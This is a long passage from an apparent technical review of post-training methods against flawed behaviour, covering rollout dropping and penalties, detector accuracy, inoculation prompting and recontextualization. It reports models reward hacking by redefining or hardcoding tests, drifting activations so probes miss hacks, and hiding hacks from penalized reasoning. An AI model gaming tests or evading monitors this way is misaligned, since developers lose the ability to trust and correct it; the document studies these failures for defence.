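The previous section described a model that answers a user's mistake with one of two sneers or a respectful reply, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pushing down the first sneer in a fixed dataset mostly made the second one more likely. In RL, the result depends on what the detector flags. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, an average training step changes the score of reply $k$ in proportion to

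$$p_k\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

where $p_k$ is the reply's probability, $r_k$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. If a flagged sneer earns −1 and everything else earns 0, the changes are:

| | First sneer | Second sneer | Respectful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags both sneers | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Detector misses the second sneer | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

A penalty moves probability toward whatever the detector doesn't flag. If the detector flags both sneers, only the respectful reply gains, because the second sneer also loses reward whenever the model produces it. If the detector misses the second sneer, that sneer gains the most, as in the fixed dataset.

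Penalties alone can teach a model a skill if there is a reliable way to check its answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems using only the wrong answers, weighted negatively (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The models improved over their starting point whether they had one attempt per problem or as many as 256, and often matched models trained with standard RL. Training only on correct answers helped with a single attempt but did worse with many, because it narrowed the range of solutions the models tried.

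Their explanation matches the table's first row. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and in a model with good mathematical knowledge many of those are right. The method should therefore do little for a model that rarely produces the right approach. Zhu, Xia and colleagues also found that performance declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for too long, and that keeping the correct answers at a reduced weight avoided this. The result doesn't transfer directly to flaws like cheating or contempt, because detectors for those make many mistakes, while an answer key makes few.

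### Dropping and penalizing with perfect labels

Wong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of dropping and penalizing flawed rollouts, using the programming problems described earlier, where Qwen3-4B could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. Their results, published in December 2025, are preliminary and come from three training runs per setting. The model redefined the function in about 0.1% of its answers before training and in 79% after ordinary RL.

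Because the researchers had built the loophole, they could label every hack correctly. With these labels, penalizing hacks left a hacking rate of about 0%, and dropping the hacked rollouts left a rate of 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained with RL in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

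They then flipped some of the labels at random to simulate a detector that is right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties still suppressed more hacking than dropping did, but dropping preserved about 2.3 points more coding performance at the same detector accuracy, across all the detectors tested. The difference in coding performance makes sense because GRPO gives the whole rollout a single advantage. If the detector wrongly flags a good solution, a penalty makes all of that solution's code less likely, while dropping only loses one example.

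Dropping too many rollouts is also a problem because it shrinks the batch. In one preliminary run, the detector eventually flagged more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed then dominated the updates.

The larger study in November 2026 used ten runs per setting and trained for twice as long. Hacking took hold in four of the ten runs in which Wong and colleagues dropped every labeled hack. If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs would all succeed about 22% of the time, so the earlier result may have been partly luck. The shorter training may also have ended before hacking took hold.

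The failure came from what the label covered. A rollout counted as a hack only if it redefined the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. That left two related kinds of rollout in training:

- **Failed attempts**, in which the model redefined the function but its code didn't pass even the new version.
- **Correct solutions with a redefined function**, in which the model solved the problem and replaced the tests anyway.

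A correct solution with a redefined function earns full reward, so training reinforces all of its text, including the part that replaces the tests. The model learns to replace the tests on problems it can solve, and the same habit produces a hack on problems it can't. The developer drops those hacks, so training never penalizes the habit.

A penalty does discourage flawed behavior. If one rollout solves the problem and replaces the tests, while another replaces the tests and fails, the first has a positive advantage and the second a negative one. Their effects on the habit of replacing tests partly cancel, while the correct code is still rewarded.

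A developer who prefers dropping should therefore label the behavior itself, whether or not it succeeded. In this environment, that means flagging every redefined test function. For flattery, it means dropping answers that flatter users, whether the users are right or wrong. Wong and colleagues moved in this direction in their later experiments by combining dropping with a more sensitive detector, meant to also catch many of the attempts.

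### How large a penalty has to be

Outside such experiments, a detector misses some cheats and flags some honest work. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $p$ the model's honest pass rate on a problem, and $P$ the penalty. Let $a$ be the share of cheats that the detector flags and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags. If cheating always passes the tests, it earns $R - aP$ on average, while an honest attempt earns $pR - fP$. Honesty pays better only if

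$$P > \frac{R(1-p)}{a-f}.$$

The required penalty grows as the problem gets harder and as the detector gets worse. Wong and colleagues normally set the penalty equal to the reward for passing, which makes a flagged hack worth the same as an honest failure. The table applies the formula to the error rates they measured before training. The "LLM judge" is Qwen3 235B, a much larger model that reads each response, and the "probe" is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations.

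| Detector | Cheats flagged | Honest work flagged | Cheating pays when the pass rate is below (penalty = reward) | Same, with double the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | never |
| LLM judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% | never |
| Probe, usual threshold | 51% | 10% | 59% | 17% |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 88% | 40% | 52% | 3% |

The model started with an average pass rate of 20% on these problems, so with the judge or either probe, the standard penalty would leave cheating profitable on many of them. This fits the results, since most runs with a standard penalty from the judge or the probe still ended in hacking. Penalties at half the standard size, or from a detector that rarely fired, didn't suppress it at all. (Easier problems also reduce the temptation, as an earlier section explained.)

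The detector's error rates usually change during training. The calculation in the table assumes they stay the same, so doubling the penalty may not be as easy a solution as it looks there.

### When training weakens the detector

A simulated detector makes random mistakes, so the model can't learn which cheats it will miss, but a real detector's mistakes are systematic. The cheats it misses keep their full reward, and training produces more like them. This resembles the second row of the sneer table, with the undetected cheat replacing the detected one.

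Wong and colleagues found that simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would work best. Qwen3 235B and a stronger model, GLM 5.1, both classified about 85% of test responses correctly, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B.

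Checking the results with a different judge may not reveal the problem, because the two judges may share weaknesses. In three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34% on the same responses.

Probes can also fail through what the researchers call representation drift, a shift in the model's internal activations that makes the probe give lower scores to the same kind of text. At first, the model learned to write hacks that the probe had always been prone to miss. The drift appeared once hacking was common. It is more worrying than an ordinary blind spot because it might also cause errors in other tools that read the model's activations. The drift was strongest in the layer that the probe read and much weaker or absent in distant layers, so a second probe on a distant layer, never used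 for training, could serve as a check.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but caused more drift. A penalty's strength, measured as its average size relative to the rest of the reward early in training, had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that hacked. Its correlation with drift was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24. The strongest setting doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every response lost some reward. In 40% of runs with this setting, the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that the probe scored as harmless.

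This can happen because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Suppose three wrong answers are flagged and receive −2.5 each, while a fourth response makes no real attempt, goes unflagged and receives 0.5. The empty response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training reinforces giving up. Such collapses were rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 training runs.

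A penalty can also make a detector less effective without any visible misbehavior. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began to hack. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them honest, and training gradually reduced this to almost zero. The probe had caught 89% of hacks from other runs before this training, but it caught only 48% of them afterwards. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have considered the run a success and missed that the model had become harder to monitor.

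Dropping a flagged rollout puts less pressure on the detector than penalizing it, because a dropped rollout has no negative weight. With probes, dropping eliminated representation drift. Reward hacking still occurred in some runs because rollouts that the probe missed from the beginning stayed in the update. With LLM judges, dropping had no benefit.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the model's own hacks from three earlier runs that had ended in hacking. Using it as a penalty suppressed hacking well. There was no drift when they repeated those three runs, but in seven new runs with the training problems in a different order, the drift was about as large as with the ordinary probe.

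Their recommendation is to drop flagged rollouts when the detector is a probe, and to set the detector to catch more flaws at the cost of more false alarms. For judges, they recommend larger models. They tested this advice, together with easier training problems, in two more environments:

- **Medical chat.** The user suggests a diagnosis, and the model earns half the reward for agreeing with a wrong one. A standard probe penalty didn't reduce this kind of sycophancy. The improved probe setup, which used dropping, reduced it by 22.4 points relative to no treatment, and performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge setup reduced it by 23.2 points with no loss.
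- **Biographies.** The model can raise its score by inventing details. The improved judge setup reduced hacking by 86.2 points, which eliminated it, but the improved probe setup reduced it by only 9 points.

In the biography environment, dropping the rollouts flagged by the probe gave slightly worse results than penalizing them. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, and dropping can't make up for the hacks it misses. The case for dropping rollouts flagged by probes therefore rests mainly on protecting the probe and on results from two environments. All of these experiments used one small model, and no treatment removed every hack without some effect on performance.

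### Adjusting rewards with an activation score

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, propose a penalty that doesn't require labeled examples of cheating. Their method, Advantage Modification, has four steps:

1. The developer writes 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair describes exploiting a metric, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gives a "shortcut" direction.
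2. During RL, each rollout gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. The method standardizes the scores within the group, giving $z_i$.
3. A rollout with an above-average score has its reward multiplied by $1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Other rewards stay the same.
4. GRPO computes the advantages from the adjusted rewards.

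The adjustment has to come before step 4, so that the group's average and standard deviation take it into account. (The paper's formula section takes the activations from the end of the prompt. Those would be identical for every rollout in a group, so the score presumably comes from the response instead.)

The adjustment that Wu and Tang describe as a discount is a penalty at the strength they chose. For above-average scores, $\sigma(z_i)$ lies between 0.5 and 1. In their setup, passing the tests earned 3.5 and an honest failure that compiled earned 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, a hack with $z_i = 1$ earns 0.94, still more than the honest failure. With $\alpha = 2$, it earns −1.6. This probably explains why hacking by Phi-4-mini fell from 84% to 25% when they raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2, then hardly changed at higher values.

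The experiments used programming problems where the model could rewrite the tests. "Solved" is the share of problems each model solved afterwards when it couldn't change the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama 3.2 3B: hacking | Llama 3.2 3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
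| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| RL without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method beat the judge on both models, reducing hacking from 79% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 75% to 16% in Qwen3-8B, though these rates are still high for a finished model. At $\alpha = 2$, an honest correct solution also loses its whole reward if its score is above average, and almost every group has some rollouts with above-average scores. This should slow learning, but in an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the problems when trained with the method, almost the same as when trained without the method.

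The main open question is whether the score stays reliable when models are trained against it. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly moved during ordinary RL, with or without hacking, but they don't report whether it moved in those models. Since probe-based penalties caused representation drift in the other study, a developer who uses this method should measure drift.

### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

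The models in the November study answered without writing out their reasoning first. Many current models do write it out, and developers read it to find flaws that the answer doesn't show. If the penalty depends on that reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less when it cheats.

Google made this mistake by accident in a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. These details come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in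 its reasoning.

The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did, the unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while the admitted ones fell by only about a tenth, so the penalty would have made hacking harder to see without making it less common.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the change in the other run. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the amount of hacking depends on the tasks as well as the penalty.

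The safest response is to give the detector only the answer and the actions when assigning penalties, and to keep the reasoning for separate checks that don't affect training. Even this may not protect the reasoning completely. Wong and colleagues cite research by Drori and colleagues in which penalties based only on a model's outputs also made its reasoning less informative. One plausible cause is that the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to avoid certain words in its answers may also avoid them in its reasoning.

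## Testing whether negative examples still teach the trait

To train a model against contemptuous replies, a developer has to show it contemptuous replies. The model may then produce them less often but still learn other things from the examples. It could learn the content, such as the wording of an insult or the command that skips a test. It could learn how to produce the behavior on request. Or it could develop a tendency to produce the behavior without being asked, which is what most evaluations measure.

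### Why a lower tendency says little about the rest

DPO and penalties act mainly on tendency. They lower $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, the probability of the flawed reply $y^-$ to an ordinary prompt $x$. Neither constrains $\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, a)$, where $a$ is a request for the behavior. Suppose a model sneers at 20% of users unasked, and sneers 95% of the time when a novelist asks for a sneering character. Training could cut the first rate to 1% and leave the second at 95%.

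A model's knowledge of a text can even grow as its tendency to produce that text falls, because avoiding the text requires recognizing it in some sense. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that models trained with negative examples became much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones. This is usually welcome, but it becomes a risk if a negative example contains a password, because anyone who can read the model's token probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely tokens and reconstruct the password from them.

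A few thousand rejected examples of a common trait like flattery add little knowledge or ability, because the model has already seen plenty of flattery in pretraining. Rejected examples are a more serious concern when they contain something new, such as a working exploit for the developer's own test system.

### Roger's password experiment

Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with random passwords, which a model can't have learned anywhere else. The model was Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so a blind guess at any token is right one time in 26. Training had three phases:

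1. The model learns to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trains it to prefer new random passwords to 2,560 fixed ones after "regular". Each fixed password appears 60 times and becomes extremely unlikely. The second half of the network stays frozen, so that the model can still use what it memorizes in other contexts.
3. SFT teaches the model to write 95% of the fixed passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continues to push all of them down after "regular".

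The other 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as text to avoid. Yet after "reverse", the model gave their tokens a probability 13% above chance, averaged over eight runs. It had apparently learned a rule like "after 'reverse', write the forbidden passwords" and applied it to passwords it had never been rewarded for writing.

The effect is real but tiny, raising the probability of each token from about 3.8% to 4.3%. Over 16 tokens, that makes a complete password about seven times as likely as chance, but its probability is still less than one in $10^{21}$. The 13% increase is also the peak of a brief rise during the third phase. Passwords the model had never seen stayed slightly below chance on the same measure, so choosing the peak doesn't explain the result. But the effect disappeared without the two prefixes or without the freezing. It also appeared only in some Pythia models, and only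 when less than a quarter of the passwords were held out.

So a model can retain knowledge from text it sees only as a negative example, but recovering that knowledge took a later phase that rewarded similar text. A long post-training process might include such a phase by accident, for example if a developer trains against some exploits and later fine-tunes on security work that uses others. The effect could be stronger or weaker in a modern model. A larger model memorizes more from fewer repetitions, which should strengthen the effect, but it may also be better at separating negative examples from positive ones. The result seems to have no published replication at any scale. In the meantime, replacing passwords and working exploits with placeholders before using a trajectory as a rejected example is an easy precaution.

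### Keeping flawed text under a label

Another approach, conditional training, still trains the model to imitate the flawed text but labels it as flawed. A scorer tags each passage as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the passage given its tag. When the model is used, the developer always supplies the good tag. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* (2023) tested this and other ways of using human feedback from the start of pretraining. Using feedback from the start satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

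Negative-aware training, proposed in 2024, does the same for agents. Each training prompt includes an instruction to produce either a successful or a failed trajectory, and after training the prompt always includes the instruction to produce a successful one. The model can then learn about tools and tasks from the failed trajectories, ideally without learning to fail.

Writing $c$ for the label, the difference from a rejected example is

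$$\text{rejected: lower } \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad \text{labeled: raise } \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, c).$$

Training on flawed text as a rejected example lowers its probability in the context where the developer doesn't want it. Training on the same text with a label $c$ raises its probability when $c$ is present, and the developer relies on the model not to generalize to contexts without the label. The loss doesn't penalize the flawed text when $c$ is absent.

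The label also has to be in the prompt. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. Every output from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning. It had learned to write the warning along with the insecure code, instead of writing insecure code only when given the warning.

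The experiment seems to have sampled only about 30 outputs per condition, since all the reported rates of insecure code are multiples of one in 30. That is enough to show that the warnings didn't prevent the model from learning to write insecure code, but not enough to show that they made no difference.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams published a more deliberate version of labeling in October 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, then remove the prompt when the model is in use. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in capitalized Spanish. When the training data included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

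They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. This fits the $1-p$ rule for SFT updates from an earlier section. If an insult has probability 0.05 under a neutral prompt and 0.80 under a prompt that asks for insults, $1-p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.20. The remaining update also happens in a context where insults are expected.

The same method also worked when models were trained on insecure code, which had made them broadly misaligned. When every training prompt included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt that only mentioned writing code for users had no such effect. *Inoculation Prompting* replaced "suppress" in its original title with the slightly more cautious "reduce trait expression" when it was published at ICLR 2026.

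Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, focused more on what a model can still learn from flawed data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hardcoding the visible test, using prompts that asked for hardcoding. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had probably learned syntax and instruction following from these solutions without learning to cheat.

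A developer can roughly predict which prompts will work by checking how strongly each one brings out the behavior before training. The correlation with success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. But a small change in wording can matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring out harmful behavior, perhaps because the model refuses.

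The developer also has to know the flaw in advance. Mallen, a coauthor of Wichers et al., notes that SFT seems to need a prompt that describes the particular cheat, while Anthropic found that general prompts were enough in on-policy RL.

Removing a flaw doesn't guarantee that the model learns the desired behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the mathematics task designed to rule out shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim, which a non-sycophantic model must do.

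### Recontextualization

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, change the prompt between writing and training:

1. The model writes responses under a neutral prompt or one that discourages the flaw, such as "be honest to the user".
2. The usual reward function scores them, with whatever faults it has.
3. Training reinforces the high-scoring responses under a more permissive prompt, such as "lie to the user".

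If a response is honest, the model learns to be honest even when told to lie. If a response is dishonest, the model learns to lie only where the prompt allowed it. (Reversing the two prompts teaches cheating, as an earlier section described.)

The method reduced the flaw in all three settings tested: tasks with easily gamed scoring rules, programming problems with one wrong test, and a chat task where a lie detector caught only 70% of lies and the reward favored the lies the detector missed. For the gameable tasks, a general prompt about overfitting to the evaluation criteria worked better than one describing the specific cheat, so the developer may not need to predict exactly how the model will cheat.

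Recontextualization can reduce deception less than ordinary RL does when the scoring is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary RL cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0%. Recontextualization can also weaken instruction following. In the lie-detector task, every training prompt included the instruction "lie to the user", but only about 25% of the responses were deceptive at the start, so the model mostly practiced ignoring an instruction.

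The same mismatch makes recontextualization affect a model's ability to misbehave as well as its tendency to do so. The trained models were harder to get to misbehave, even when explicitly prompted to. Inoculation doesn't reliably have this effect. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave on request.

### Whether the trait stays behind its label

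There is good evidence that a label can suppress a trait under ordinary prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation cut broad misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Inoculation did better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported a 75–90% reduction in misalignment in its production RL and has started using the method to train Claude.

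Dubiński and colleagues also provide the best evidence for leakage. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other prompts. Even "You are a direct, honest assistant" led to misaligned answers, though not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when tested without a system prompt. But restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar wording,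 so it is hard to predict how much the persona will return under other prompts.

In a control described in the first section, users asked for insecure code for teaching, and the trained model seemed well behaved. But when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in similar classroom language, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. The user's stated purpose had apparently worked as a label, though an imperfect one for GPT-4.1.

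Two changes to the training data reduced the leak. The table covers models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. It shows how often they gave misaligned answers to other questions when the inoculation prompt was added back.

| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
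| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model with reasoning on, reasoning then deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with reasoning kept | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment, but on-policy answers didn't help Qwen3-32B. Reasoning seems to help by spelling out that the wrong answer is part of a game. However, most of the drop in misalignment for DeepSeek occurred even with the reasoning deleted, so something else in those answers or their format must matter more. On-policy text and written reasoning are both normal in RL, which may partly explain why Anthropic's results look better than those from SFT.

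Other work suggests that the label's form matters more than its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring a trait back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had under the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label, which should be hard to trigger by accident. But prompts without the word still raised misalignment if they resembled the training prompts, and negating the label often failed to switch the behavior off.

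Some of the apparent confinement may not come from the label's meaning either. A model trained under one fixed prompt and tested under another may show less of everything it learned. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In most of the seven published setups they repeated, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed traits. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the desired trait along with the unwanted one. When they replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases, the desired trait usually came back, but in most setups the unwanted one did too.

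They still think that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly in the intended way, and the comparisons with placebo prompts support that. Most likely, labels do make the model less prone to show the trait unprompted, though by less than simple tests suggest, and leave its ability to show the trait largely intact. That could be acceptable for a model that always runs under one known system prompt, but it is riskier when customers write their own.

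Flawed text can still teach the trait when it is left unlabeled among good data. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A few flawed trajectories that a filter misses could therefore teach a model a trait that appears only in contexts resembling those trajectories.

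### An experiment that would settle more of this

These studies mostly compare labeled flawed text with unlabeled flawed text. None of them trains against the same text and then looks for the trait under the same range of prompts. A direct comparison would take one set of flawed trajectories and treat it in different ways, starting each time from the same model and the same sound trajectories:

- **Discarded.** The model trains only on the sound trajectories.
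- **Rejected.** DPO pairs each flawed trajectory with a sound one for the same task.
- **Labeled.** SFT includes the flawed trajectories under a prompt that asks for the flaw.
- **Labeled with an irrelevant prompt.** This measures conditionalization.
- **Unlabeled.** This shows how strongly the data teach the trait.

DPO may change the model regardless of what the pairs contain, so a second group that discards the flawed trajectories should also get DPO, using pairs in which neither response has the flaw.

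The flaw could be cheating on programming tests with several invented commands that make the test program report a pass. No model could know these commands from pretraining, so they help distinguish what a model learned in post-training from what it already knew. The developer would keep a list of similar decoy commands that never appear in training.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Does the model know the commands? | How well it picks them out from the decoys, and whether their probabilities are unusually high or low |
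| Can it cheat when asked? | How often it cheats on request, with refusals counted separately |
| Does it cheat unasked? | How often it cheats on ordinary tasks, under varied system prompts |
| Has the trait spread? | Dishonesty in unrelated chats and in agent tasks |

Tests should count refusals separately because a model that declines to cheat may still know how. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) does this for memorized email addresses. It separately measures what a model reveals under targeted questions, what it reveals without being asked and how often it refuses, and it excludes addresses that a model could guess.

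The test can use the six system-prompt conditions from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026): no prompt, an irrelevant prompt, a negated version of the label, a prompt from a related domain, one that shares keywords with the label, and one that shares its structure. In the paper's three harmful-advice setups, prompts with the same structure leaked the most for one version of its method. The test should also include agent tasks, because Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chats at Anthropic removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some agent tests.

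A last step would repeat Roger's idea with a modern model. After the main training, the developer would briefly teach each model to use half of the invented commands, then check whether it also starts to use the other half more than the decoys. If models in the rejected group do and those in the discarded group don't, the rejected group learned usable knowledge from the negative examples.

Distinguishing a 1% cheating rate from a 3% rate takes about 800 answers per group if the answers are independent. Answers from the same training run won't be, because runs differ so much. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never called themselves Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers. Ten training runs with 100 answers each would be much more informative than one run with 1,000.

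On current evidence, the rejected group would probably cheat least when nobody asks it to. It would probably also recognize the commands better than the discarded group, but be about as able as that group to cheat on request. The labeled group would probably be the most able to cheat on request and the most likely to cheat under prompts that resemble its label. The least certain result is whether the rejected group would ever cheat unasked more often than the discarded group. Only that outcome would show that negative examples teach the trait itself.

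## Choosing a treatment for each trajectory and checking the result

A developer has to identify flawed trajectories before treating them, and will misjudge some. These mistakes do much more harm under some treatments than others, so the choice of treatment depends first on how often the detector is wrong.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. How reliable is the detector? If many flagged trajectories are sound, the developer should discard or rewrite them and use none as negative examples.
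2. Does the training set contain other sound solutions to the same problem? If so, discarding the flawed one costs little. The remaining questions matter when sound solutions are scarce, or when the model still shows the flaw after training on clean data.
3. Can the flaw be cut out locally? If so, the developer can mask or delete that passage and keep the rest.
4. Does a close and sound counterpart exist, or can a model write one? The counterpart can replace the flawed version in SFT. If the detector is reliable, the two can also form a preference pair.
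5. Does the flaw show in the text at all? If the source model has a trait that its text may carry invisibly, no edit will remove it, and the developer should regenerate the data with another model. This applies to unflagged trajectories too.

For the third question, an unreadable tool call is an easy case, and *Traverse* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, masks such turns. Other flaws run through the whole trajectory. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that some programming runs passed every unit test but severely damaged training because the agent kept repeating itself. Its filter removes any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

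For the fourth, *DCRM* (2025) proposes measuring how close a counterpart is by comparing the difference in quality between two responses with their edit distance and the difference in their log-probabilities. A good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences. The rewriter's instructions affect how close the pair is. In *TD-DPO* (2026), which builds pairs to reduce sycophancy, the chosen responses GPT-4.1 wrote were 40% longer when the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, while the rejected ones were only 19% longer, so length became a stronger clue to which response was chosen.

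### A batch of 10,000 trajectories

Suppose 600 of 10,000 trajectories are flawed, and the detector catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 540 flawed trajectories and 470 sound ones.

If the developer discards all 1,010 trajectories, 60 flawed ones remain among the other 8,990, which reduces the flawed share from 6% to 0.67%. That is still more than half the 1.2% share of cheats in Khalifa and colleagues' SFT data, which was enough to spread cheating.

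If the developer uses the flagged set as rejected examples, the 470 false alarms, 47% of the set, train the model against sound behavior. The table compares what happens to them under each treatment.

| Treatment | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Discarding | The model loses one sound example, and 5% of the sound data in total |
| Masking | The model loses only the steps that the detector marked |
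| Rewriting | A rewrite replaces sound text, perhaps with a new error or an unfamiliar style |
| Rejected example | The model becomes less likely to write the sound response |
| Penalty in RL | The same, and the mistake can recur throughout training |

The 47% figure depends on how common the flaw is. If only 100 of the 10,000 trajectories were flawed, the same detector would catch 90 of them and flag 495 sound ones, so 85% of what it flagged would be sound. As a developer's data gets cleaner, a detector becomes less suitable for choosing negative examples, even if it still works for discarding.

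A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, then among the 1,010 trajectories the first detector flagged, it would also flag 486 of the flawed ones and only about 24 of the sound ones. The developer could use those 510 as rejected examples, about 5% of which would be sound, and discard the other 500. But two language models often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. A program that compares files and a judge model that reads the reasoning are more likely to make different errors.

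When a false alarm becomes the rejected response, both responses in the pair are usually sound. If the label is then no better than chance, about half of those pairs, or 23% of the whole set, favor the worse response. Experiments with deliberately flipped preference labels give a rough idea of how much this harms training. In one setting in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 69.8% with 40% flipped.

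Some methods limit this damage. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of labels caused a drop of 8.7% for DPO but only 2.9% for its own method, which penalizes only the riskiest tokens. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives doubtful pairs less weight. With up to 30% of labels flipped, its small model still did slightly better than one trained by DPO on clean labels. Both papers flipped labels at random, but real detectors' mistakes follow patterns.

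### Patterns in the detector's mistakes

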